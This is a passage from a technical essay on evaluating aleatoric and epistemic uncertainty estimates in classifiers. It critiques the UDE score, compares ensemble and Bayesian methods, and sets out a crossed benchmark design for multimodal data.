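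| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.904 | 0.985 | 0.545 |
| Total uncertainty, twice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For ImageNet, the score is (0.001 + 0.026 + 0.947 + 0.015)/4, or about 0.25. Nearly all of it comes from the aleatoric estimate changing with the amount of training data. The epistemic estimate passes both of its tests. A method that missed every target by 0.25 would have about the same score but behave very differently, so a benchmark should publish the four terms.

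The fine-tuned ensemble does slightly worse than the reference point. (The paper's text and table disagree about which of its two orthogonality terms is 0.904 and which is 0.985, but this doesn't affect the total.) The ensemble's three networks all started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights and disagreed very little. De Jong and colleagues conclude that findings about pretrained models do not carry over to models trained from scratch. That is plausible, but the two ensembles also differ in size and architecture. The fine-tuned one has three ResNet-18 networks, while the one trained from scratch has ten small networks with three convolutional layers each. The ensemble trained from scratch also scores 0.332 in this comparison but 0.415 in the paper's main one, though the fine-tuned ensemble's 0.545 is worse than both.

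Pretraining is unlikely to explain the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found. Their CIFAR-10 models were not pretrained, yet the correlations were mostly higher than for their pretrained ImageNet models.

De Jong and colleagues recommend deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition as the best current method. Their own averages over four datasets favour Flipout:

| Method | Entropy decomposition | Gaussian logits |
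|---|---|---|
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |

MC-DropConnect works like Monte Carlo dropout but switches off individual weights instead of whole units. On CIFAR-10, Flipout's aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.585 with the error rate under label noise, compared with 0.927 for the ensemble. But it hardly responded to data size, with a correlation of 0.130 compared with −0.902 for the ensemble. Flipout's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from this weaker response to data size, not from tracking the error rate better under label noise.

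Differences in setup may explain why Flipout has a good average here when Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found that it gave zero epistemic uncertainty. The earlier study used Flipout in several layers with no prior distribution over the weights, while the later one used it in a single layer with a prior. The score also depends only on correlations, so very small epistemic estimates can score well if they change in the right direction.

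### What the error score misses

Correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, so the UDE can penalize a correct response as heavily as a wrong one. Suppose four levels of label noise raise the error rate in equal steps, and the epistemic estimates are 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 nats. The estimate barely changes, but its correlation with the error rate is 1, which gives the worst possible orthogonality term. Even a perfect estimate could get this penalty, since swapping labels should raise epistemic uncertainty slightly.

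An estimate that rises from 0.1 to 0.3, stays at 0.3 and returns to 0.1 has a correlation of 0, the best possible term, even though it tripled before falling back. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses a ratio of percentage rises, which does account for size. It also adopts orthogonality as the right criterion. Reporting the change in nats beside each correlation would cover both size and orthogonality.

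Random variation can also worsen the score. If an estimate changes only by chance between runs, its correlation over four settings is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1 (assuming normally distributed noise), so the correlation's average absolute value is 0.5. A perfectly separate pair would then score about (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25 in a single run, as bad as the ImageNet ensemble, which had one run at four noise levels and four data sizes. The ensemble's aleatoric failure is still credible because the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 with seven data sizes and repeated runs.

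Using errors as a substitute for true uncertainty is a more basic problem, because the error rate can stand in for aleatoric uncertainty only if the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. Randomly swapping a moderate share of the training labels does not change an ideal classifier's accuracy on clean test labels, so any rise in the error rate on those labels comes from imperfect learning, which is epistemic.

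De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that the score also assumes a linear relation between error and uncertainty, but this matters less. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, noise rates of 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent give entropies of 0, 1.11, 1.79 and 2.21 nats. The entropies rise in shrinking steps, but their correlation with the noise rate is still 0.98. Rank correlation, which de Jong and colleagues suggest for measures with a more strongly curved relation to error, would raise this to 1.

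They describe averaging over whole datasets as the main limitation. An average can stay the same even when every estimate in it changes. For example, in a two-class problem, a model that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible gives each photograph an aleatoric estimate of 0.5 nats. After enough training, the estimate is 0.693 for photographs that are truly ambiguous and 0 for clear ones. If 72 per cent are ambiguous, the average is 0.5 before and after training. Comparing those two stages would show perfect orthogonality, although the amount of training data had changed every estimate.

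### Why the two parts interfere

That example illustrates a criticism from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The average entropy of the members is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty based on what the model has learned so far, and it can be higher or lower than the true value. The estimate is therefore unreliable when the model's epistemic uncertainty is high.

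A separate problem is that total entropy has a ceiling, so the aleatoric and epistemic estimates cannot both be high. In a two-class problem, an aleatoric estimate of 0.60 nats leaves at most 0.093 for the epistemic one. De Jong and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data whose classes are distinct on the left of a plot and overlap on the right. Moving away from the training data raised the epistemic estimate on the left, as it should, but not on the right. The ceiling cannot explain the ImageNet correlations, because it would force one estimate to be low when the other is high, and a thousand classes leave far more room for both.

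Wimmer and colleagues also list properties that any good measure should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same if the plausible probabilities move without spreading out. The disagreement term does not have this property:

| Member A | Member B | Gap in the first class | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.075 |

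The gap between the members is the same, but the disagreement is nearly four times as large near the edge. Label noise pulls predictions towards the middle, so it can lower the epistemic estimate even when the members stay equally far apart. In de Jong and colleagues' second experiment, this fall could offset a rise caused by less informative labels, leaving the line flat even though label noise affects the estimate.

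Another approach is to train a separate output for each kind of uncertainty instead of dividing a total. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains an aleatoric output to match the entropy of annotators' labels and an epistemic output partly to predict the model's errors. A penalty keeps the weights behind the two outputs from overlapping. But a model also makes errors on ambiguous inputs, so its errors reflect both kinds of uncertainty. The two outputs could still learn the same signal through separate weights, so such a model needs the same tests as an ensemble.

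### Choosing a score by the decision

Much of the dispute over definitions matters only if it changes what someone does. Suppose the reserve has two uncertain photographs and can send only one to a zoologist. The model's expected losses, in nats, are:

| Photograph | Aleatoric | Epistemic (regret) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Sharp lynx | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

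The blurred animal has the higher total, so the reserve should withhold that prediction if it only wants fewer wrong labels in its records. But the lynx has the higher regret, so sending it to the zoologist would be a better use of the zoologist's time.

Paplhám and colleagues prove that one family of scores covers both aims and the compromises between them. The best rule for which predictions to accept, given limits on total loss and on regret, is a threshold on

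(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

where λ runs from 0.5, which ranks inputs by total uncertainty, to 1, which ranks them by regret alone. In the example the lynx overtakes the blurred animal at λ = 0.55.

This gives another test of separation. A method passes if, for every λ, some weighted sum of its two estimates ranks inputs as the true values would. Paplhám and colleagues call the shortfall the Pareto gap and scale it so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. On most of their datasets, total loss and regret ranked the inputs so similarly that the test could not show whether having two estimates helped. On the two where the rankings clearly differed, the median method's best combination of estimates had gaps of 0.40 and 0.28, only 4 and 9 per cent smaller than those of its best single estimate. On this evidence, the second estimate that current methods report adds very little.

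The common substitutes for a direct test also disagree with each other. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well their epistemic estimates identified regret. This ranking correlated only weakly with the rankings by near-OOD detection (0.18), far-OOD detection (0.04) and active learning (0.18). Which epistemic estimate is best therefore depends on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the best measure for choosing when to abstain is the one built from the same loss as the task.

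Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, examine the scores themselves. Consider an alarm that should sound when a lynx is near. Let a false alarm cost c and a missed lynx 1 − c, so that the best policy is to sound it whenever the probability of a lynx exceeds c. Each common score corresponds to an assumption about which values of c matter:

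- Log loss weights each c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as c = 0.5.
- The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability, weights every c equally.
- Accuracy counts only c = 0.5, where both mistakes cost the same.
- Expected calibration error matches no weighting at all.

They propose choosing the weights to suit the expected decisions. For example, if missing a lynx is about nine times as bad as a false alarm, most of the weight should lie near c = 0.1. Such a score measures the quality of the final probabilities, so it cannot show whether two estimates are separate. Researchers can still use it to test whether separating the estimates led to better decisions, by comparing a system that uses both estimates with one that uses only the total.

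### A crossed design for several modalities

De Jong and colleagues vary label noise with all the data and vary data size with no added noise. A crossed design also tests the combinations, which can reveal failures that neither experiment would detect. These invented estimates for a two-class problem show how:

| Training labels | Training data | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
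| Clean | All | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clean | One tenth | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Noisy | All | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Noisy | One tenth | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The first three rows look perfect because each change moves only the estimate it should. In the last row, the epistemic estimate should be at least 0.40, since the model has few labels and many are wrong, but the ceiling of 0.693 nats limits it to 0.11.

A multimodal version needs noise in the inputs as well. Because such noise can change both kinds of uncertainty, its results should stay separate from the UDE. A designer can reduce the problem by degrading a fixed share of the images, recordings and texts in every training set, independently of each other, so that the degradation is familiar. The same trained model can then classify test samples with any combination of clean and degraded modalities, eight in all. The designer can keep the same classes out of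 every training set, which requires no additional models. The estimates should respond as follows:

| Change | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More swapped labels | Rises by the calculated entropy | Rises slightly |
| Fewer training samples | Stays level | Rises |
| One modality degraded in a familiar way | Rises when the model uses that modality, unless the others settle the label | Stays about level |
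| Held-out class | Has no correct value | Rises |

The designer should check each row for every subset of modalities. If traffic noise raises the aleatoric estimate of an image-only model, the software has a fault. If the noise leaves the fused estimate unchanged, the images and texts may already be enough to determine the label, or the model may never have learned to use sound. Estimates for each modality alone would help distinguish these two cases.

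Detection of held-out classes needs a separate score. When de Jong and colleagues held out one class at a time, they expected the aleatoric estimate to detect it no better than chance, with an AUROC near 0.5. For deep ensembles, the AUROC averaged over four datasets was 0.743 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.741 for the epistemic one. They attribute this result to networks that map new and familiar inputs to the same internal features, and they left the test out of the UDE.

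Wizgall and colleagues found that results also depend on which OOD inputs a designer picks. They trained models on white wines and used red wines as OOD inputs. One of the methods whose estimates were closest to the true epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.979. When they matched the red and white wines by distance from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.534 and a deep ensemble did best, with 0.666. A designer could apply the same matching to held-out classes to check whether a detector responds to more than distance.

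Four levels of label noise, four data sizes and five random seeds make 80 training runs. Ten-member ensembles, the size that Hofman and colleagues use in their benchmark, bring this to 800. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Design | Settings | Training runs | With ten-member ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 7 | 35 | 350 |
| Label noise crossed with data size | 16 | 80 | 800 |
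| The same, with a separate training set for each of four levels of input noise | 64 | 320 | 3,200 |

Late fusion triples these figures, because each run trains three networks, one per modality. For comparison, de Jong and colleagues say their full procedure takes 54 training runs, or 540 with ten-member ensembles. They found that four steps per experiment usually gave a score within 0.05 of the ten-step score, which supports using four levels here.

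A group that trains the 800 ensemble members can publish every member's class probabilities, so that others could test new ways of splitting the uncertainty without retraining. The files would take up about 6.5 gigabytes for LUMA's 4,200 test samples and 3,859 held-out ones, with 42 probabilities per sample for each modality in both a clean and a degraded version.
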